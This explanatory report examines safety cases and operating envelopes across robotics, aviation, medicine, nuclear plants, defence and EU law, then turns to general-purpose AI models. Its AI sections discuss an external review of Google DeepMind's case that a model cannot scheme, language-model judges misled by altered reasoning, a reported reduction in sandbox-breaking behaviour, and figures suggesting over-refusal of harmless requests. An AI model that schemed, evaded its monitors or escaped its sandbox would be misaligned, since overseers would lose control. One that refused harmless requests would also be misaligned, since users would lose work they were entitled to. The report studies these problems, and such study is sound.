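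That limit works for either problem alone but not for both together. On a wet floor with someone walking towards it, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 5.77 metres, so the engineers have to lower the limit to about 0.5 m/s. A well-organised safety case helps them notice this because they can trace which sub-claims and tests depend on the floor, the speed and the behaviour of the staff.

### Three methods compared

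Design basis analysis and stress tests often supply evidence for a safety case. The robot's engineers used design basis analysis when they chose the broken brake as the failure to design for and calculated the stopping distance. They could add a stress test by searching a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a collision.

| Method | Question it answers | Output | How it typically misleads |
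|---|---|---|---|
| Design basis analysis | Can the system withstand a fixed list of events within set limits? | The events, the protections against them and the operating limits | People stop studying whatever is off the list |
| Stress test | How does the system fare in a chosen severe scenario? | A loss, a remaining margin or a point of failure | People take a pass in one scenario as a pass in others |
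| Safety case | Is there good reason to run this system in this place? | An argument with its conditions and evidence | Authors argue for a conclusion they already hold |

### Eight engineering steps

Bloomfield and Rushby place the safety case at the end of a longer process. They describe eight steps, which for the robot would be:

1. Describe the environment, including the floor, the staff and the ways sensors fail.
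2. State the system requirements, meaning what the robot has to achieve, such as delivering shelves to packers.
3. Analyse the hazards that arise when a robot with those requirements works in that environment.
4. Write safety requirements, such as stopping before contact with one brake broken, and set acceptable failure rates.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they deal with all the hazards.
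6. Specify how the robot will work.
7. Build it, and verify that the specification and the finished robot meet the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the assurance case, a broader term for a safety case that can also cover properties such as security.

The engineers repeat the early steps because a remedy can create new hazards. If they add a system to put out battery fires, for instance, they have to ask what happens when it fails or goes off by mistake.

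Bloomfield and Rushby found that modern aircraft accidents trace to wrong requirements. This finding concerns step 5, which can expose mistakes in any of the first four steps. Step 7 has a clean record in modern aviation, even though verification there consists mainly of code review, automated code analysis and testing. The near miss in the warehouse was also a failure of step 5. The robot met its requirement, but the requirement was based on the assumption that people stand still.

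Verification is still important despite this record. Aviation companies spend a great deal of time and money verifying software that people wrote to a specification. Steps 6 and 7 are much harder for a neural network, because engineers can't say in detail how it will work. For a general-purpose model, the first five steps are difficult too, because its developer often doesn't know where customers will use it.

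Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same list to "guaranteed safe" AI, a family of research proposals for obtaining mathematical guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. They find that it addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7. The steps it leaves out include hazard analysis, validation of the requirements and the overall case, which they consider the most important steps and the easiest to get wrong.

### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

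Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in writing a safety case. Their method, Assurance 2.0, is meant to make authors look for reasons they might be wrong.

Engineers build the argument from five kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing it with a more precise one. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. A step often needs a side-claim to be deductive. For example, showing that the robot is safe against collisions, falling loads and fires proves that it is safe only if those are all the important hazards, so the engineers have to state and defend this separately, as they do in sub-claim 1.

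Anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument. A reviewer of the robot's case might write, "Dust on the scanner may cut its range below 3 metres." The engineers must refute the doubt with evidence or accept it openly as a residual risk. They keep refuted doubts on file so that later reviewers can see which concerns have already been dealt with.

The authors also ask how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. Suppose the engineers think there is an 80% chance that the scanner detects people at 3 metres in the warehouse. They test it in a clean laboratory. It would pass 99% of the time if they are right, but also 95% of the time if they are wrong, because the laboratory has no dust. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises their confidence only to

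(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 80.7%

In the dusty warehouse, a scanner with the problem might pass only 10% of the time, so a pass there raises the engineers' confidence to 97.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim, such as "the scanner passed the laboratory test", from a useful one, such as "the scanner will detect people at work". The engineers need a separate argument to get from the measured claim to the useful one.

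A finished case should be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors and reviewers can't think of any new information that would change their judgement. The standard is demanding, but it depends on what they can imagine. For example, people at the warehouse won't record dust as a doubt if none of them thinks of it.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. The British government commissioned an independent inquiry from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave and published it as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

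The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review found that many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. NASA's managers had been similarly reassured by shuttles that came back with damaged seals.

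In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a judge, described the failings of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence had paid the aircraft's manufacturer to write it. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40% of the risks were still unresolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The compartment where the fire started had no system to put it out, and the safety case did not address this.

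Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That is plausible, because anyone who looked could have seen the hazard. The aircraft had leaked fuel since the 1970s, and the hot pipe ran close to where fuel could collect.

Haddon-Cave found the same habits in other military safety cases. Authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so their cases became "self-fulfilling prophesies". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and sometimes padded documents to justify the bill. Some drew diagrams of their arguments that were yards long, and the complexity gave readers false comfort. An inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors checked paperwork instead of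 what happened in practice.

He still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed writing them in-house, making them short and easy to understand, and giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York similarly advised authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work was needed.

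The ministry set up a new safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010. The MAA's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, includes a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod. But Feakins and colleagues point out that the ministry rejected risk cases. The name "risk case" probably mattered less than the other reforms, since authors can assume that risks are under control as easily as that an aircraft is safe. Involving the crews would have brought in people who knew the aircraft and had the most to lose.

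Assurance 2.0 addresses part of the problem. Under its rules, nobody could have called the Nimrod safety case finished while 40% of its listed hazards were still open. However, someone with authority has to enforce those rules, and the officials who accepted the Nimrod case could have seen that it was incomplete.

The criticism continues. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended returning nuclear safety cases to their original purpose as documents for the operators' own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Evidence that safety cases work is also hard to find. More than half a century after the nuclear industry adopted them, *Safety Cases* (2020) was still discussing how researchers could measure whether safety cases meet their users' needs.

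### Conditions on claims about AI

Developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have written safety cases into their safety policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) distinguishes two ways to put an operating envelope into a claim. A constrained claim holds only within stated limits, for example when authorised employees give the system text from internal sources. An envelope-constrained claim also requires the system to detect when it has left its limits and move to a safe state, such as halting or handing over to a person.

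The robot's case is envelope-constrained because of sub-claim 4. If the engineers removed the floor sensor, they could still claim that the robot is safe on dry floors, but someone else would have to keep it off wet ones. The envelope-constrained claim is more useful to the warehouse but needs more evidence, because the engineers have to show that the sensor detects water and that the robot can then stop safely.

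Few authors provide evidence of that kind. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about AI, and found that no more than a tenth linked their claims to monitoring and managing the system in use. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without showing that the baseline was safe.

Companies that build on another developer's model have a further problem, because the developer may update it without telling them. A bank could complete a safety case for a chatbot on Monday and be running a different model on Tuesday. The context of its safety case therefore has to include the model version, and the bank needs a way to learn when it changes.

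### A critique of AI safety cases

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues criticised AI researchers for adopting the term "safety case" but leaving out most of the practice. Engineers in other industries start a safety case during design and maintain it until the system retires. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, based on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

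They also found a basic gap in one published template, which gave evidence but no argument for its claim that an AI system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Without an argument, a reader can't tell why a model's failure on certain tests should mean that it poses no such risk.

Their alternative begins with ordinary risk management. Developers would keep a log of hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't eliminate, and name the person who accepts the risk that remains. For example, a developer worried about chemical weapons could remove dangerous material from the training data, then train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then record how often the refusals still fail. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that might help with weapons of mass destruction or deceive its developers. The case includes controls during development, at release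 and afterwards.

One framework they criticize, published by Clymer and colleagues in 2024, was explicitly limited to deployment decisions, so its narrow scope was deliberate. The criticism still matters for developers who rely on such a case, because a release test shows how a model behaves now but gives little idea of whether the same training process will produce a safe model next time.

### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

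In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. They argued that it was almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using and monitoring it. Lacking either ability would be enough to rule out such harm, and tests suggested that the model lacked both.

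Six outside reviewers examined DeepMind's scheming inability safety case using Assurance 2.0, each working about one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit but found important parts missing.

| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
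| Definition of the system | Unclear whether the case covered the language model alone, or also its tools, memory and guardrails |
| Environment | "Internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Definition of severe harm | No threshold, so the reviewers chose their own: over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties |
| Hazard analysis | Three kinds of sabotage, with no argument that the list was complete |
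| Conditions for lapsing | Validity for "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable trigger for a new assessment |
| Remaining doubts | Several that DeepMind had raised itself, without saying how large the risks were or why they were acceptable |

The missing system definition makes the safety case hard to judge, because a model that can only answer questions has limits that the same model doesn't have when it can use company software. A safety case for a robot would be just as hard to judge if it left out whether the robot had brakes.

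The conditions under which the case lapses matter even more, because AI companies are working to improve some of the abilities the model must lack for the case to hold. Planning and situational awareness make a model more useful, but they could also help it scheme. The reviewers wanted the case to state the model version, deployment and level of ability it covered, and the changes that would require a new assessment. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a level of stealth and situational awareness for the company to track. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached that level.

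The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both mistakes got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide them.

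Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike clearly qualifies. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's paper was mainly about scheming. But the paper's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned (had aims its developers did not intend), and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim that broad. A misaligned model with access to an update system might do similar damage with a single bad change. The examples therefore seriously weaken the broad claim and, to a lesser extent, the narrower one about scheming.

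The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. The laboratory test of the dusty scanner had the same weakness.

The review also has limits. The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They had little contact with the company. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review was not an independent test of the method. The team had also noticed many of the problems on a first reading, before the structured analysis began, so having experienced outsiders read the case may have contributed as much as the method did.

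### A case that its readers understand

Some of the reviewers tried using DeepMind's case as a customer might. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The company would benefit from a safety case for the model, which it could build into its own case for the robots, but AI developers don't currently supply one.

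The trial also exposed problems with relying on the ability to withdraw an agent that starts to scheme. The company might take too long to respond after detecting the scheming, the agent's abilities might grow while the safety case was still in force, and robots already sold would still contain code the agent had written.

Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that whoever approves a system should sign a short statement of what they do and don't understand about the system, the argument for its safety and the decision to approve it. Examiners could then ask the signer to predict what would happen if, say, the floor under a robot became wet. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

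## AI components with a fixed task: aviation, medicine, nuclear plants and defence

A safety case is much easier to understand when the AI has only one job, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants have long approved equipment for a stated purpose under stated conditions, and they are now fitting machine learning into those rules. Defence researchers propose a similar approach for AI agents, whose job is harder to define.

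### Aviation: an envelope within an envelope

In guidance published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define two operating envelopes. The operational domain covers the whole system in terms a pilot would recognise, such as weather and location. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the learned component, in the finer detail that engineers need to choose training data and monitor the component's inputs in flight.

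Suppose a network finds runways in images from a camera that records 50 pixels per degree. (All figures are illustrative.) Pilots may use it within 6 kilometres of any runway at least 30 metres wide. The engineers trained it on runways that appear at least 20 pixels wide. From 6 kilometres, a 45-metre runway is about 21 pixels wide, but a 30-metre one is only 14. The narrow runway is inside the system's operational domain but outside the network's operational design domain (ODD). The engineers must either cut the range to 4.3 kilometres for narrow runways or collect more training images in which runways appear narrower. EASA expects applicants to record such dependencies.

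The applicant proposes the limits and EASA decides whether to accept them. EASA's guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at approval, so they can't keep learning in service. It also covers only systems that assist people or work under human oversight.

EASA also limits how much harm a failure may do. Aviation engineers grade equipment by the consequences of its failure, from A for catastrophic and B for hazardous down to D for minor. EASA won't at first accept machine learning in components graded A or B. This limit is sensible because aviation rules allow a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flight hours, and by the rule of three, showing that a network met that rate would take 30 million hours without a failure.

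The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The company replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small neural network. It gave the FAA the network's ODD, along with an account of the training data and test results, and the company and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would be enough. Collins chose this function because it was graded D. The network only makes suggestions, and the pilot can ignore them.

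The FAA calls any output a network gives for an input outside its operational design domain (ODD) "unintended behavior", so even a correct answer to such an input counts as unintended.

The FAA also thinks the draft of ED-324, a standard that European and American industry bodies are writing together, concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. This is a strong objection. With ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests have missed. In a neural network, nearly every neuron takes part in every answer, so one test can reach 100% coverage and still show almost nothing about whether the network works correctly.

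Engineers therefore have to cover the ODD instead of the code. EASA requires applicants to demonstrate complete coverage, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). But EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into an ODD for the network, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026).

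Even thorough tests leave gaps between test points. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers have to assume that if a network has learned the right responses to two similar images, its response to an image between them will lie between those two responses. Some algorithms don't reliably behave this way.

Most of these rules are still drafts. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance, which adds systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no person present. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected ED-324 in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31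 December. The first edition will cover only grades C and D.

### Medicine: intended use and changes agreed in advance

A medical device's envelope begins with its intended use, a statement of what the device does and for which patients. The manufacturer writes this statement, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it.

In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that tells the user how to move an ultrasound probe to get standard views of an adult's heart. A doctor still interprets the images. Narang and colleagues reported in 2021 that eight nurses with no ultrasound experience had used it to scan 240 patients. In 98.8% of patients, the images were good enough to judge the size of the heart's main pumping chamber.

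Caption Guidance was also an early example of a device with a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance how the software may change. The manufacturer can then make the agreed changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The plan consists of a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*.

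Suppose a company's plan lets it retrain its software for new models of scanner. The company must test each new version on people who have the disease, and may release it only if it can be 95% confident that the software detects at least 90% of cases. If the software detects 190 cases out of 200, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 91%, so the version passes. If it detects 19 out of 20, the detection rate is also 95%, but the lower end is only 76%, so the version fails. The plan therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the required detection rate.

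It also has to specify which version the company compares each new one with. If every version may be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule. NASA gradually loosened its limits on damage to the shuttle's seals in the same way. Comparing each version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents small losses from adding up like this.

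A change of scanner can greatly increase an AI system's error rate. In 2018 De Fauw and colleagues, from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, tested a system that reads eye scans and recommends how urgently each patient needs treatment. It was wrong for 5.5% of patients on the type of scanner that had supplied its training data, and for 46.6% on another type. The researchers then retrained the part that interprets the raw scan, using images from the second type, and the error rate on that type fell to 3.4%. A change control plan suits this kind of repair well, but someone first has to notice that the scanner is different.

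Differences between hospitals can be harder to see. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. A network ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but 82% of the time on images from a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from one of the original systems and about 1% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital system alone would have scored 86% on the same measure. A network could also identify almost perfectly which system an image came from.

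An intended use such as "detecting pneumonia in adults" would have covered all three hospital systems. Medical manufacturers could follow aviation by writing a second, more detailed envelope for the network, listing scanner models, image settings and the share of patients expected to have the disease. A hospital could then check itself against the list before switching the software on.

The National Academies warn that a system working in the open world will encounter new things even inside its operational domain. For example, a program approved in 2019 to read chest X-rays would have been given X-rays of Covid-19 patients a year later without leaving its intended use, and no list of conditions could have included the disease before anyone had seen it.

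### Nuclear plants: assuming that the AI does its worst

Nuclear operators use little AI in plant control, and regulators have mostly published principles. In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators issued a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It starts from existing nuclear safety principles and bases the level of care an AI system needs on how much harm its failure could cause and how autonomously it operates.

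In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to leave those decisions to large language models. They also advised planning for the AI's failure so that the plant can keep running or stop safely without it.

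An operator can avoid much of the argument about an AI's reliability by assuming it fails in the worst way its connections allow, then showing that conventional protection limits the harm. *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) calls this protection a "Guardian Angel" and gives emergency diesel generators and the reactor protection system as examples. The AI can then make a nuclear plant more efficient without the plant relying on it for safety.

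If an AI adjusts a reactor's control rods, the worst it can do with them is pull them out as fast as the motors allow. Designers already analyse this fault because an ordinary controller could cause it too. Their analysis bounds the effect of every rod command the AI could send, so engineers don't need to understand the network to know how bad the result could be.

Engineers do need to know how often the AI could cause the fault. Suppose the original analysis expected the fault once in 100 years, the highest frequency at which ONR's cut-off allows a single protection system. If nobody can say how often the AI would cause the fault, the engineers might pessimistically assume once a year. Serious accidents would then be 100 times as frequent as the cut-off allows, and the plant would need a second, different protection system that fails no more than once in 100 demands.

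Better evidence about the AI could make the second system unnecessary. Valiaveedu suggests dividing a frozen network's inputs into ranges and counting its failures in each, which is practical because software can run far more trials than a pump can. Suppose a network spends 99.9% of its time in normal temperatures, where it gives a wrong command once in a million decisions. In the remaining 0.1%, it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. The rare temperatures account for about half of its wrong commands, so the engineers should concentrate their tests there.

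The worst-case argument also assumes that the AI can't weaken the protection. Valiaveedu warns against treating an AI's failures as independent of other failures. An AI that schedules maintenance, for example, doesn't operate the controls, but it could wrongly advise staff to postpone work on the emergency pumps that the operator relies on for protection.

A single AI could also cause several faults at once. If it controls the rods and the cooling water and runs the control-room displays, one error could raise the reactor's power, reduce its cooling and mislead the operators. Designers normally analyse one starting fault and one additional failure, so their bounding cases might not cover this combination. Giving each AI only one function and keeping the protection system's sensors and power supply separate can limit the danger. These precautions would also help in a chemical works or a water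 treatment plant.

### Defence: a bounded mission

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They concluded in August that evidence from such testing can't support broad claims about how such a system will behave, but could support narrower ones.

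They propose a bounded mission envelope, in which the armed forces trust an agent only for a stated role, such as planning or advising, under stated assumptions. An agent might plan supply routes for one brigade, using a fixed list of data sources, with no power to issue orders. Testers would draw situations from the envelope and report how much of it they had covered, as developers of automated vehicles do.

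Testers would have to examine how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself, because a supply plan can look sensible even when the agent took a bridge's condition from an outdated report. Richard and colleagues want testers to show that they can recognise such plans. Richard and colleagues also want software to check an agent's most consequential actions against fixed rules before the actions take effect.

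An agent may behave differently each time it faces the same situation, so testers have to measure this variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 95%, they need about 430 runs of each version. Few developers seem to do enough runs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, which found that for seven of them the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

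People can't read every step of so many runs, but using a language model as the judge is also risky. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to decide what people should look at, not to certify a system.

An envelope is also harder to write for a battle than for a road, because an enemy, unlike fog, will look for the agent's weaknesses. Suppose testers divide the envelope into 1,000 equally likely kinds of situation and the agent fails in only one. Random testing gives a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but an enemy who discovers that situation can make the agent fail every time. Testers therefore need to search for failures deliberately, because the rate from random sampling is a poor guide to performance against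 a capable opponent.

The agent may also gather memories or gain new tools after the tests, so a result from March may not describe the agent that commanders use in June. EASA avoids this by freezing the model, but much of an agent's usefulness comes from the information it gathers. Richard and colleagues propose giving evidence an expiry date and naming someone to take responsibility for each remaining uncertainty. Commanders would then have to keep renewing their decision to use the agent.

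### The two boundaries in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't cover systems exclusively for military use. For other high-risk AI, it contains legal versions of both engineering boundaries.

The operating envelope corresponds to the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. Because sales material counts, a company can't write narrow instructions and promise customers something broader. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

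The worst plausible failure corresponds partly to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs should foresee that a manager might use the scores to choose whom to dismiss, and assess that risk too. The law has no equivalent of ONR's figure of 1 in 100,000 a year, so providers have to judge what is foreseeable. A regulator may later disagree, once the misuse has happened and seems more obvious.

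The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies the idea to a new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A provider whose system isn't meant for this must still have adequate safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". This legal design basis would therefore include reworded requests but probably not a rebuilt model. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

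The amendment also gives more weight to how the provider describes the system. An AI system now performs a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, even inside a regulated product. This spares harmless software from heavy paperwork, but a reactor engineer would also consider what a component could do when it fails.

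Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Kind of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

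Aircraft and machinery have their own rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery regulation, so that they apply by 2 August 2028, and take them into account when it makes aviation rules. The warehouse robot would come under the machinery regulation.

### What each sector takes on trust

The sectors make different assumptions about what lies between the AI and an accident.

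| Sector | Who sets the limits | Outside the limits | Failure assumed | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Applicant, with the regulator's approval | Any output counts as unintended, and the crew must manage without it | One with limited consequences, because grades A and B are excluded | The network behaves smoothly between the points that engineers tested |
| Medicine | Manufacturer, with the FDA's authorisation | The device may go on giving answers as usual | A wrong result that a clinician can catch | Each hospital resembles the ones in the tests |
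| Nuclear | Operator, under its licence | Conventional protection takes over | The worst command the AI can send | The AI can't weaken the protection or call on it too often |
| Defence (proposed) | Testers, for the authority that fields the agent | Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions | An unsafe plan that looks acceptable | The tests resemble what a real enemy would do |

These arrangements, except the nuclear one, also rely heavily on a person to notice the AI's mistakes. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators in September that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that automation tends to improve routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails.

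Dratsch and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

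The radiologist is therefore not an independent layer of protection. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. If its mistakes didn't influence experienced readers, those readers would still be wrong 18% of the time, so both would be wrong in 0.9% of cases. With the influence Dratsch and colleagues found, both are wrong in about 2.8%, three times as many. A reactor's protection system avoids this problem because it takes its own measurements and never receives the AI's output. Hospitals could do the same by asking doctors to record their own reading before they see the AI's, although this would lose some of the time the software was meant to save.

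## General-purpose models and agents: can an envelope be written?

Regulators can write envelopes for runway detectors and X-ray software because each has one job, but the same general-purpose large language model may draft a lease and then install software on a company's servers.

Sceptics conclude that nobody can draw an operating envelope for such a model. Their argument has two premises:

1. An envelope needs conditions that people can describe and a system can detect.
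2. Nobody can describe open-ended language and tool use in that way.

If both are true, a general-purpose model has no envelope, and much of the engineers' method fails too. Nobody could show that a bounding case covers every permitted situation without knowing what the permitted situations are. The model also couldn't move to a safe state on leaving its envelope, because there would be no defined boundary to detect.

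### Can anyone describe the inputs?

A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out an envelope. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels can take about 10^24,000 forms, yet aviation engineers still write design domains for camera systems, because a few measurable quantities, such as distance and visibility, largely determine whether the system will work.

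Nobody has found similar quantities for text. "How do I switch off the cooling pumps?" is a routine question from a trainee operator, but the same words from an intruder are alarming.

Developers can still detect some dangerous topics, though not precisely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If that is right, more than half of the requests the older safeguards blocked were probably harmless.

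The sceptics are therefore largely right about the inputs to a model that anyone may use for anything. Their argument is weaker where they assume that an envelope has to describe inputs, because a company can also limit who uses a model, what they use it for, and what the model can do.

### An envelope for each use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, observed that most assessments cover a model's general properties but not where people will use it. She argued that without an envelope, the risks of a general-purpose model are "intractable" to evaluate because it has too many applications.

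She compared this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. In her view, assessors shouldn't try to evaluate a model for all conceivable tasks before they evaluate it for one.

Khlaaf's domain has five categories. This table applies them to a chatbot that books appointments for a clinic.

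| Category | What assessors list | Clinic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whose data the system uses | Patients, and receptionists who correct bookings |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | Messages that patients type |
| Protected characteristics | Groups who might suffer more harm | Age, disability, language |
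| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Patient records, staff time |

Assessors work through combinations of the categories and ask what could go wrong in each. For the clinic, they might combine typed messages with language and find that the chatbot could misunderstand patients who write poor English and give them the wrong appointment. One of Khlaaf's own examples combines health, training data and race to identify a skin-cancer program that misses tumours on darker skin because it was trained on too few examples of them.

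This makes the search for hazards manageable, but it doesn't give software a boundary to check. A sensor can measure 5 millimetres of rain an hour, but "human health" has no measurable limit, and a patient may ask the clinic's chatbot about a divorce. Khlaaf's proposal also doesn't cover how likely each hazard is. Developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so they can't work out failure rates from the design.

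Her claim that risk is intractable without an envelope is a persuasive argument against certifying a model for every use, but developers can still learn some things in advance. If a model can't write working malware, that remains true whether it is used by a bank, a school or a hospital. Google DeepMind relied on this kind of inability when it argued that its model could not scheme. Such an inability helps in every application, but only until the model improves.

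Assessing each use separately also requires knowing what the uses are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026), a review of the field, found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Companies also adapt one another's models and build them into larger products, and there is no standard method for recording who depends on whom.

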